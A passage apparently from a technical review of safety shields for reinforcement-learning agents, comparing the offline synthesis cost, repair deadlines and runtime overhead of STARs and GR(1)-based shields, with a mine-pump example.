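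The only reported offline time is the hour for Overcooked-AI. If that hour applies to the largest graph, the prototype processed about 600 states per second. At that rate, the four-road junction would take 11 minutes and the eight-road junction nine months, even ignoring the larger junction's additional edges. A compiled program should be far faster, since each attractor computation needs to visit each edge only once. Anand and colleagues also suggest merging states that need the same shielding.

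Synthesis after a change has a tighter deadline than the first synthesis. For STARs, a new objective requires solving another game on the same graph, which in the worst case takes as long as the first. Repairing a GR(1) specification can take several rounds of synthesis. Georgescu and colleagues expect this loop to become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs. They pause the agent during repairs, which is easy in a simulation. In their model of the mine, water can rise by two units per step, so with the pump off it can climb from the high-water mark at 10 to the maximum of 18 in four steps. A repair at a real mine would have to finish before then, or the engineer would need a safe default for the pump.

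Both methods should add little computation at runtime. STARs looks up the conditions for the current position, updates a few counters and rescales a short list of probabilities. The GR(1) shield checks whether each action leads out of a stored set. Neither has to call a solver at every step, unlike the shield of Corsi and colleagues, which slowed their agent down by a factor of more than 30. But both need the current state of the model and of any specification automaton, and STARs must keep its template in memory for every position the agent might reach.
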